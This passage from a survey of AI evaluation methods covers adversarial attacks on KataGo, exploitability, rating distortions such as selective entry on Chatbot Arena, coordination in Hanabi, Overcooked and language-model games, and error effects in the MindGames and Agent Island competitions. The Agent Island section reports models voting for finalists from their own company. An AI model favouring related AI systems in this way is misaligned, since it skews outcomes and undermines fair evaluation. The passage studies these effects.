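| No defence, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |

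The vision transformer also lost to attacks with rings. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason, and the rules then prevent the recapture it had predicted.

The defences helped somewhat. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, reports that the December 2023 version lost only 27% of its games to the ring attack when it had 65,536 visits. But after nine rounds of training, the defender beat all the earlier attackers and still lost to a new one that had used less than 5% as much computing power. A tester who used only the old attackers would have called the program safe, but its record against them was a relative score that didn't cover the new attacker.

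Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about positions it avoids creating.

### What exploitability measures

Exploitability measures how badly an agent can lose. It is easiest to define in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Such a game has a value $v$, the amount that the agent can expect when both sides play an equilibrium strategy. If $u(\pi, b)$ is what agent $\pi$ expects against opponent $b$, its exploitability is

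$$\text{Expl}(\pi) = v - \min_b u(\pi, b)$$

The minimum covers every strategy the rules allow. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. The best reply is to play rock every round, which wins 60% of the time and loses 20%. The agent's exploitability is therefore 0.4 per round. An agent that chooses each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0.

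This score is absolute because it already accounts for the worst possible opponent, whether or not anyone has built it, so new agents cannot change the result. The baseline is also stable, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same value. In most games with more players or with shared interests, different equilibria can give an agent different values.

An agent's worst opponent is hard to find. Researchers can calculate it exactly in some small games, but not in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. As Wang and colleagues explain, an adversary gives only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability. If a fair game of Go has a value of 50%, the exploitability of KataGo with 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points. A low bound may just mean that nobody has searched very hard, so measured exploitability depends on the attackers, even though true exploitability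 does not.

In Go, knowing a player's exact exploitability would not be very informative either. KataGo's is probably close to the maximum of 50 points, because an opponent that knew its reply to every position could steer it towards its mistakes. A beginner's is probably close to the maximum too. Researchers therefore also report how much computing power an attack needs. This measure distinguishes KataGo from a beginner, but it depends on the method of attack.

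Low exploitability is also a poor guide to how well an agent does against weak opponents. An agent that picks rock, paper or scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, including a program that always plays rock. To beat that program on average, an agent has to play paper more often, which a third agent could then exploit by playing scissors.

### Forty-three programs for rock-paper-scissors

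Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, argue that testers should report both abilities. Their benchmark uses 43 programs, mostly from a competition in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds, so an agent can study its opponent's earlier moves and try to predict the next one.

An agent's population return is its average result per match against a program drawn at random from the 43. Its within-population exploitability is the most that any of the 43 programs wins against it. The aggregate score is the population return minus the within-population exploitability.

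| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocainebot | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Biopic | 196 | 37 | 160 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 | 121 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Phasenbott earns more than Biopic on average but finishes behind it because one opponent beats Phasenbott badly. Random play shows the limits of exploitability most clearly, since it is almost impossible to exploit but earns nothing. Its exploitability of 9 is sampling noise, because taking the maximum of 43 noisy results selects the one in which random play was unluckiest.

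Iocainebot, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move. For each, it also works out what to play if the opponent has anticipated its reply, and so on, then uses whichever line of reasoning has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second competition, adds better predictors. Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model with no training for the game, predicts the opponent's next move from the match history and plays the move that beats it.

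A high population return is fairly good evidence that an agent can predict what another agent will do, because fixed habits do not bring much success against such a varied group. But the return also depends on which programs are in the group. A program that always plays paper has a return of −614. Adding 27 copies of the program that always plays rock would raise that to about +9, above the return of random play.

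Agents can also learn how particular opponents play instead of learning to predict opponents in general. PopRL trained against the same 43 programs that later tested it. Lanctot and colleagues checked the effect with a similar learning system, IMPALA. Its return was about 220 when it trained against all 43 programs, but only 120 to 130 when it trained against 33 and played the other ten. Part of its skill therefore carried over to new opponents, which a test against familiar ones could not have shown.

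A program can lose by more to an opponent from outside the 43. Lanctot and colleagues trained learning systems to beat each program, and these won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for each program's strongest opponent among the 43. Within-population exploitability is therefore a relative estimate of an absolute quantity, and it was about a quarter too low on average. Greenberg's value of 4 means only that none of the other programs beats it by much.

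### Copies and selective entry on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena gives language models Elo-style ratings. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site calculates the ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Companies often release several versions of a model at once, so the pool contains many near-copies.

Near-copies of a model distort such ratings only to the extent that the results are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. If strength were a single number, the fit would recover the same differences between models however many copies took part. The distortion therefore depends on how much the models' strengths vary with the opponent and the prompt. The order of the Game Arena ratings hardly changed when the pool grew, which suggests that the distortion is often modest for language models.

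Choosing which scores to publish can distort ratings even when there are no cycles. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which would turn an even match into an expected score of 64%.

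Some of this gain can be real, because a company that tests ten different versions may find a better one, but the rest is luck. If ten versions are identical and each estimated rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average. The researchers confirmed on the real site that submitting several versions helped even when they were identical. Rating the chosen version from a fresh set of votes would remove the luck, but using a different formula to combine the old votes would not.

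### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Prompts can be redundant too. Suppose model A gives better answers to 60 prompts and model B to 40. If someone adds 30 slight variations on prompts that favour B, B will lead 70 to 60, even though neither model has changed.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests this on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of difficult prompts. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses the prompt and two others choose competing models. The researchers added redundant prompts aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. The top-ranked model then fell down the Elo ranking, while the rankings based on the game's equilibrium did not change.

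In a two-player zero-sum game, choosing the most even equilibrium is enough to stop copies from distorting the ratings in Nash averaging. With three players, researchers found that similar rules for choosing a single equilibrium did not always protect the ratings, so the rule has to be designed to handle copies.

Many games among agents are not zero-sum. In bargaining, for example, both sides gain from a good deal. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first rating that does not change when copies of a strategy are added, in games with any number of players and any mixture of competing and shared interests. The rating uses a coarse correlated equilibrium. If a referee draws a strategy for every player from a known distribution, that distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium when no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always using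 one particular strategy. A strategy's rating reflects how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it.

With these methods, ratings no longer depend on how many copies of a model, strategy or prompt someone has added. They still depend on which different ones are present, as the example with the well showed. The methods also don't help against selective entry, because a lucky score is already wrong before they combine it with others.

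### Tasks as voters

Another approach uses voting theory. It treats each task as a voter, ranks the agents by their scores on that task, and combines the rankings with a voting rule. A task with scores in the millions then counts no more than one with scores below ten, but a narrow win on a task also counts as much as an overwhelming one.

Whether copies matter depends on the voting rule. Suppose agent A does better than B on three tasks and B does better than A on two. The Borda count gives an agent one point for every rival it beats on each task, so A leads by 3 to 2. Now someone enters a slightly worse copy of B, which finishes just behind B every time:

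| | Points on A's three tasks | Points on B's two tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B takes the lead because it gets a point from its copy on every task. The Formula 1 points used in the General Video Game AI competition have the same weakness because they also reward an agent for each place it finishes above others.

A Condorcet winner is an agent that beats each other agent on a majority of tasks. A still beats both B and the copy by three tasks to two, so it remains the Condorcet winner. Adding more copies of its rivals would not change this, but adding an agent that beats A on most tasks would. Some pools have no Condorcet winner. For example, if the agents rank A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, each agent beats one rival and loses to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors.

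*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes Soft Condorcet Optimization, which still produces a rating for every agent. The method looks for ratings whose order disagrees with the tasks' rankings on as few pairs of agents as possible. It replaces the count of disagreements with a smooth approximation so that a computer can improve the ratings in small steps. The best solution always puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Below first place, adding agents or tasks can change the order.

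*Active Evaluation of General Agents* also compares how quickly different methods approach the correct ranking when each result costs money. Elo did consistently well despite its known faults. Soft Condorcet Optimization performed about as well on artificial data and significantly better on real results from Atari games. Elo is therefore often good enough for ranking a varied group of agents with limited data. Neither Elo nor the voting methods were designed to find an opponent like KataGo's adversary, because they can only rank agents using results someone has already collected.

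## Cooperative games in which the score belongs to the team

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players with a maximum score of 25. The score is absolute for the team as a whole, because the scale is fixed and there are no opponents or other outsiders to affect it. It is still relative for each member, since replacing a teammate can turn a 24 into a 3. As with the shared rewards in the 2012 experiment, each member's score includes what the others achieved.

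### How Hanabi works

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and on each turn a player does one of three things:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
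- **Discard a card.** This recovers a token.
- **Play a card.** If it is not the next card in its stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Each card in the stacks is worth one point. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but many researchers let it keep the points it had.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed Hanabi as a test for AI. They calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs, so players have to infer more from a hint than it literally says. For example, if a teammate points out a single red card, the player holding it may infer that it is playable now, because there would be little other reason to mention it. A shared way of interpreting hints is called a convention.

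### Conventions that only copies share

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so no other player needs to understand its conventions. Bard and colleagues report two-player self-play scores for three learning programs: 20.64 for Rainbow, 22.73 for ACHA and 23.92 for BAD. SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, scored 22.99.

The next test was cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. The players were the best Rainbow agent and ten ACHA agents from different training runs. Each agent scored at least 20 when paired with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply when the agents were paired with each other, and some scored almost nothing with any other agent.

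The ACHA agents had learned incompatible conventions. One used colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard. Another used different colours to show which card to play. Either convention works well if both players use it. When the researchers paired ACHA with SmartBot, SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that SmartBot's rules assumed no player would make.

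In Hanabi, two players who follow different equilibria may fail completely. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, where each player can safely use any equilibrium strategy.

### Training for a partner with other habits

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 point when paired with a copy of itself. But two agents trained separately will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one that strangers can tell apart from the rest.

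Their training method, Other-Play, looks for the strategies that make this average as high as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} J\big(s_1, \phi_k(s_2)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected score, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two players' strategies, and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_n$ are all the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them differently for each player. A convention such as "blue means discard your first card" then fails during training, so the agent stops using it.

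Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to a strong self-play method called SAD. They also tried an extra task in which the agent learned to predict which of its cards were playable. Each method produced twelve agents, which then played with each other:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
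| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are within 0.16 points of each other, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. But Other-Play does not remove every private convention. An agent can still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", because shuffling the colours does not affect this rule.

Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points a team had when it ran out of lives. Teams with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three.

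### When the best agent in self-play is the worst partner

The reversal is easy to see in a smaller game from *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025). Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The team gets 2 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and loses 2 points if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, the team gets 1 point.

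Suppose agent A always chooses the first action and agent B always chooses the third. The stranger, an agent trained separately, always chooses the second.

| | With a copy of itself | With the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | −2 |
| Agent B | 1 | 1 |

A scores higher in self-play but is the worse partner for the stranger. If a share $p$ of A's partners choose the first action and the rest choose the second, A averages $2p - 2(1-p)$. This exceeds B's score of 1 only if $p$ is above 75%, so the ranking depends on how common A's convention is in the pool.

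Researchers usually report the gap between average self-play and cross-play scores as a measure of how much agents rely on private conventions. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues almost closed this gap with ordinary self-play. They gave the agents an unusually large bonus for keeping their choices varied during training, and afterwards had them always take their most probable action. The resulting cross-play scores were higher than those of all earlier specialised methods. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all training runs agree produced very weak players.

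A small gap may only mean that training always leads to the same convention. Bard and colleagues' Rainbow agents learned nearly identical strategies in every run, although nothing in their training prepared them for unfamiliar partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agreement survives when the training software differs, using 11 versions of Other-Play in Yokai. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Two laboratories that use the same method may therefore produce compatible agents, at least with Other-Play in Yokai. Playing with a person or an agent trained by another method is a harder test.

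### Overcooked with a model of a person and with real people

Overcooked is a video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simple version for two cooks. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps. There are five kitchens, which create different problems, such as narrow spaces where the cooks block each other.

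Carroll and colleagues explain why good results in competitive games may not carry over to such tasks. If an agent expects perfect play from an opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one of their examples, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. But if it expects perfect play from a partner, it can do much worse than expected when the partner makes a mistake. In the matching example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

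The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split the games into two sets. For each set, they trained a program to imitate the players. The first program served as a training partner for a new agent, and the second stood in for a person in the test.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even a program that imitated people. In one kitchen, a self-play agent used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with a human model learned to use both pots and scored much higher with the stand-in.

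With 60 real people, the agent trained with a human model was best in three kitchens and about level with the best self-play agent in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do. For example, in a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Part of these agents' score with people was therefore due to human flexibility. The analysis left out games in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (P = 0.06).

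### Fixed stand-ins for human players

Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used 147,621 games from the website hanab.live to create four fixed programs to stand in for human Hanabi players. Programs that only imitated people often failed in unfamiliar positions, and they scored zero in about 71% of three-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers then trained them further by self-play, penalizing departures from human habits, which cut this figure to 0.27%. The two-player stand-ins still predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen.

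Entrants register in advance and play 1,000 games with the stand-ins over the internet. They cannot download the stand-ins, so they cannot train with them. The stand-ins are therefore a reference population, like the archived Tsinghua programs. Researchers also use frozen populations in games where the players' interests partly conflict.

Among the first entries was an agent from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a method that trains agents in levels, the first of which uses no conventions at all. These are some of the average scores, with 0 for any game in which the team lost all its lives:

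| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Training with imitated people | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Imitation followed by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| The stand-ins with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

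The ranking changes with the number of players. Training with imitations of human players did far better than Other-Play in two-player games but worse in three-player games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model without special training for Hanabi, rose from near the bottom to the top, although it played only 100 games in each setting instead of 1,000.

Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested whether the stand-ins behave like human partners. The stand-ins also represent a particular community. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) points out that competitive players on this website learn conventions that the community publishes and teaches. An agent could score well with the stand-ins and still confuse a family playing Hanabi for the first time.

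### Language models as teammates

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi, with each team consisting of copies of one model. The best models, including o3 and Grok-3-mini, averaged about 15 to 18 points. Experienced human players score about 18 to 23, and the best specialised programs score more than 23 in self-play. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not show how well current models play.

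In this study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player games with a copy of itself, compared with 5.43 with the human stand-ins. The difference cannot all be attributed to the partner, because Ramesh and colleagues let failed teams keep their points. With the stand-ins, DeepSeek-R1's median score was 0, so at least half its games counted as 0. Even with the description of human conventions, the median was 0 and the average 9.91, so the games it did not fail averaged about 20 or more. The instructions to the model also differed. Ramesh and colleagues note that the same model scored only 6 points in two-player games on an earlier benchmark.

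When language models had to keep their own notes on the game, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored between the two, so their scores did not collapse as those of mixed teams of ACHA agents did. This result covers only one pair of models, and other language models do develop incompatible conventions.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can signal by turning on a light, which loses the team no points, or remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5. She can also end the game, which earns the team 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Bob declines to guess, the team earns 0.5.

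The light works perfectly if both players read it the same way, but they have no chance to agree on its meaning. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so if Bob always guesses, signalling is better only when the players have more than a 75% chance of reading the light the same way.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. GPT-5.2 took the same signal to mean a dog and called that the natural convention. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the safe 5 points. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often, but made GPT-5 mini coordinate worse. When all the models received the same short statement of general principles for coordination, they consistently took the safe 5 points.

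Language models can also lose points when they work with their own copies. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) gave each of two agents part of the information needed for a task. A single agent given both parts kept 93% to 99% of its score with the information in one piece. Splitting the parts between two copies of the same model caused a further drop three to ten times as large, so most of the loss came from coordinating. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also found that models good at solving mazes alone did worse with an identical copy. In pairs of different models, the result depended heavily on which model started the conversation.

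### Giving credit to one member

A team's score does not show how much each member contributed. One solution is to average an agent's scores over a set of partners. Another is to put the agent in place of a member of an existing team and measure the change:

$$\text{credit}(\pi) = J(\pi, c) - J(\rho, c)$$

Here $c$ stands for the teammates who stay, $\rho$ for the member who leaves and $\pi$ for the agent that replaces it. In Ramesh and colleagues' mixed teams, for example, replacing one o4-mini with Grok-3-mini raised the score by about 1.7 points when Grok-3-mini took only one turn in five.

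If every agent replaces the same members of the same teams, both methods rank the agents identically, because the formula subtracts the same amount from every agent's score. The rankings can differ when agents have worked in different teams. Suppose X raises a strong team's score from 20 to 21, while Y raises a weak team's score from 8 to 13. X has the higher team score, but Y has the higher credit. Comparing the team scores assumes that the two teams were equally good to begin with. Comparing the changes assumes that X and Y replaced equally good members and that a point is as easy to gain at 20 as at 8, which is doubtful when the maximum score is 25.

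A member's credit also depends on which agent replaces it in the comparison, even when the team's behaviour is the same. Two copies of agent A score 2 points in the three-action game. If agent B replaced one copy, the team would score 1, so each copy has a credit of 1. If the stranger replaced one copy, the team would score −2, so each copy has a credit of 4. The two credits in the second comparison add up to 8, although the team scored only 2. Much of the value comes from the match between the players, and the formula counts it once for each of them.

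A larger team may also fail because the other members cannot work with each other. Bard and colleagues therefore recommend filling every seat except the newcomer's with copies of one agent, and reporting how a team made up only of those copies does. This makes it easier to assess the newcomer, but real teams may contain several strangers. *Off-Belief Learning* found that three different agents were a harder combination than two copies of one agent and a newcomer.

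### One ability or several

An agent's score with one kind of unfamiliar partner can be a poor predictor of its score with another. The self-play agent that the board game club tried scored 23.99 with its own copy, 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random numbers used in training, and 9.15 with people. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play agents in three-player Hanabi scored 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 with a program that imitated people.

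Human partners also differ from one another. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents were better Hanabi partners than human experts for a varied group of players. With expert partners, however, the human experts did better. The groups were small, but if the pattern holds, the ranking depends on the share of experts in the pool of partners.

Partners may also want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked player who uses only tomatoes. An agent trained with many different partners still added onions and ruined the soup. Its training partners had used different conventions, but all had aimed for the most valuable soups.

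There is also some evidence for a general ability. Other-Play improved results with other agents and with people. *MECoBench* (2026) found that models which did well alone in simulated physical tasks also tended to do well in pairs, although InternVL3.5 did well alone but struggled to cooperate. In *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), language models' team scores correlated with ratings of how well they reasoned about what other players knew. Neither correlation shows that the same models would do well with every kind of partner.

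The results are consistent with scores depending on both general skill and knowledge of particular conventions. The same DeepSeek-R1 model scored 5.43 in two-player games with the human stand-ins, and 9.91 when its instructions described their conventions. A tester can make learning these conventions part of the test by letting agents observe their partners first. Bard and colleagues recommend showing each agent ten games that its future teammates have played with copies of themselves. Their own agents could not use such games, so those agents' near-zero scores with unfamiliar partners do not show how well an agent that can learn a partner's conventions would do.

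## Social games among language models

In Hanabi, all the players want the same result, but many other social games give some players a reason to lie, or to form an alliance and later betray it. Researchers use such games to test the social skills of language models, and usually rank the models by how often they win. But a model can win because an opponent made an illegal move, it was assigned an easy role, or the voters liked its style, so a high rank does not by itself show social skill.

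### Four games at MindGames

Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, describe a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, and examine what its rankings measured. Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds:

- **Colonel Blotto.** Two players secretly divide 20 troops among three battlefields. The player who sends more troops to a field wins it, and the player who wins more fields wins the round. A game has nine rounds.
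- **Three-player prisoner's dilemma.** In each of five rounds, the players chat and then decide, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect.
- **Codenames.** In each team of two, the spymaster gives a one-word clue and the partner guesses which words on the board it refers to.
- **Secret Mafia.** Two of the six players are secretly mafia and eliminate someone each night. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to eliminate. The other side includes a doctor, who can protect a player, and a detective, who can investigate one.

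The prisoner's dilemma shows how such games can test alliances. Two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose A defects against everyone, while B and C cooperate with each other and defect against A. A earns 2 points a round, and B and C earn 4 each. Only the highest total wins, so A loses. If B and C also defected against each other, all three would tie on 2 points. A's result therefore depends on whether B and C can form an alliance, even though A plays the same way in both cases.

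After three months of open play, the organisers froze the qualifying agents, reset their TrueSkill ratings and ran a final stage of 4,264 games. The "efficient" division admitted only models with downloadable weights and up to about nine billion parameters, while the other division had no size limit.

### When somebody else's mistake decides the game

Language models often make moves that the rules forbid or that the software cannot read. The four games deal with these errors differently:

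| Game | What happens after an invalid move | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The software changes it to "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | The player may retry once, then loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | A voter may retry once, then is out; the software corrects the doctor and detective | 50.3% |

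Errors were much more common in the open stage, occurring in 85.4% of Codenames games and 77.9% of Secret Mafia games. The 0% for the prisoner's dilemma is partly an artefact, because a player that garbles a decision to defect cooperates instead. The player may lose points, but the game continues and no error is recorded.

The usual mistake in Codenames is an illegal clue, one that gives away a word on the board. An agent that avoids this mistake can win more often than others even if its legal clues are no better than theirs. Suppose every other spymaster gives an illegal clue in 20% of games, the tested agent never does, and all the remaining games are even. As spymaster, the agent wins the 20% of games in which its opponent errs and half of the other 80%, or 60% in total. As guesser, it wins 50%, because its own spymaster and the opposing one are equally likely to err. Averaged over the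 two roles, its win rate is 55%. The two highest win rates in the efficient division were 58.0% and 56.5%, and both agents gave few illegal clues, so avoiding them could account for most of their advantage.

In Secret Mafia, the organisers counted how often each agent made errors and how often it was in a game where another player did. These are the top five agents in the efficient division:

| Team | Games | With own errors | With errors by others | Ended by another's error | Win rate |
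|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 130 | 4 | 129 | 61 | 73.1% |
| Tungsten | 132 | 10 | 131 | 63 | 64.4% |
| Odyssean | 106 | 0 | 105 | 46 | 46.2% |
| Phoebus | 122 | 11 | 121 | 58 | 48.4% |
| Order of the Phoenix | 132 | 111 | 92 | 53 | 13.6% |

Each of the top four agents played only one game without any errors. Most errors were minor ones that the software corrected, but nearly half the games ended because of another player's fatal error. On average, these games stopped after fewer than three turns, instead of the usual eight to twelve, so there was little time for deception or deduction. (The rules in *MINDGAMES* state that a fatal error removes only the player who made it, whereas the error statistics count the game as ended.)

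The organisers conclude that this ranking depended mainly on surviving other agents' errors. Their figures support this better for the bottom of the table than for the top. Order of the Phoenix made errors in most of its games and rarely won. But errors cannot easily explain why RLGaming won 27 percentage points more often than Odyssean. Odyssean made no errors, and other agents' errors ended a similar share of both agents' games (47% and 43%). RLGaming was probably more skilled in some way, but only about half its games lasted long enough to identify how.

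Colonel Blotto gave cleaner results, at least among the leaders. The top three agents in the efficient division made no fatal errors in 446 games, and opponents' errors ended only six. Lower in the rankings, Odyssean's agent lost 77 of its 79 games through invalid moves. Seventy-one of those losses were to Corleone's agent, because the matchmaking system kept pairing the two. Corleone's win rate of 39.9% amounts to 73 wins, so it won only about two of its 112 games that ended normally. It still finished fourth, with a rating far above Odyssean's.

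As a rule of thumb for other competitions, the organisers suggest treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to other players' failures if more than about 30% of games contain errors and games cut short by errors typically end before half their normal length. By this standard, the prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto gave the clearest evidence of strategic ability, while Codenames results reflected both strategy and rule-following.

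### Votes from relatives in Agent Island

In *Agent Island*, seven models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*, using anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they hold private conversations, make speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists, so a player has to help remove others without losing their support.

Connacher Murphy, who designed the game, ran 999 games with 49 models. As of May 2026, GPT-5.5 led with a skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex with 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% that each of seven equally skilled players would win on average.

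The scoring model assumes that only the players' skill affects who wins, but the companies that made them also matter. Murphy examined the final votes in games where the two finalists came from different companies. After allowing for the general popularity of each company's models, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models. It was 10.4 points for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but these three estimates were not statistically significant. The players were anonymous, so voters may have preferred finalists whose arguments resembled their own.

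A preference of this size can decide games. Suppose five voters each independently have a 50% chance of choosing an OpenAI finalist, so that it wins half its finals. If OpenAI models with a 65.7% chance of choosing it replace two of those voters, it wins about 62%. An OpenAI model's score could therefore rise when other OpenAI models join the pool, even if no model becomes more persuasive.

The preference is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lead over the next three models, because they also come from OpenAI. It may have helped all four against Claude Opus 4.7, which came fifth. Murphy acknowledges that the scoring model leaves out such effects.

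### Separating role from skill in Werewolf

Werewolf, the third game in the first Game Arena report, resembles Secret Mafia. Two werewolves face six villagers, including a doctor and a seer who learns one player's role each night. If a model repeatedly fails to give a usable answer, the software passes on its behalf. Passing is always legal, so a formatting error does not end the game.

The standard rules favoured the villagers because the seer could announce its role at once and the doctor could then protect it every night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested changes to the rules by having Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each set. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. Their win rate fell to 56.7% when the doctor could not protect itself or the same player twice in a row, tied votes eliminated nobody, and the order of speaking and voting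 rotated.

Even with these rules, a model's win rate depends partly on its roles. The researchers therefore rated each model with a method like the equilibrium ratings described earlier, but with roles in place of prompts. Imagine one player who chooses a role $r$ and two others who choose models $A$ and $B$. If $v(A, r)$ is the share of games that model $A$ wins in that role, the payoff for choosing $A$ is

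$$v(A, r) - v(B, r)$$

and the payoff for choosing $B$ is the negative of this. The player who chooses the role receives the size of the difference, whichever model is ahead. For example, suppose A wins 60% of games as a werewolf and 58% as a villager, while B wins 45% and 57%. The gap is 15 points for werewolves and 1 point for villagers, so the role player has more reason to choose the werewolf. A model's rating is its average advantage over the opponents and roles that appear in the equilibrium.

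These are the results from 31,472 games, with ordinary Elo ratings for comparison:

| Model | Equilibrium rating (percentage points) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.10 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.36 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31 | 110 |
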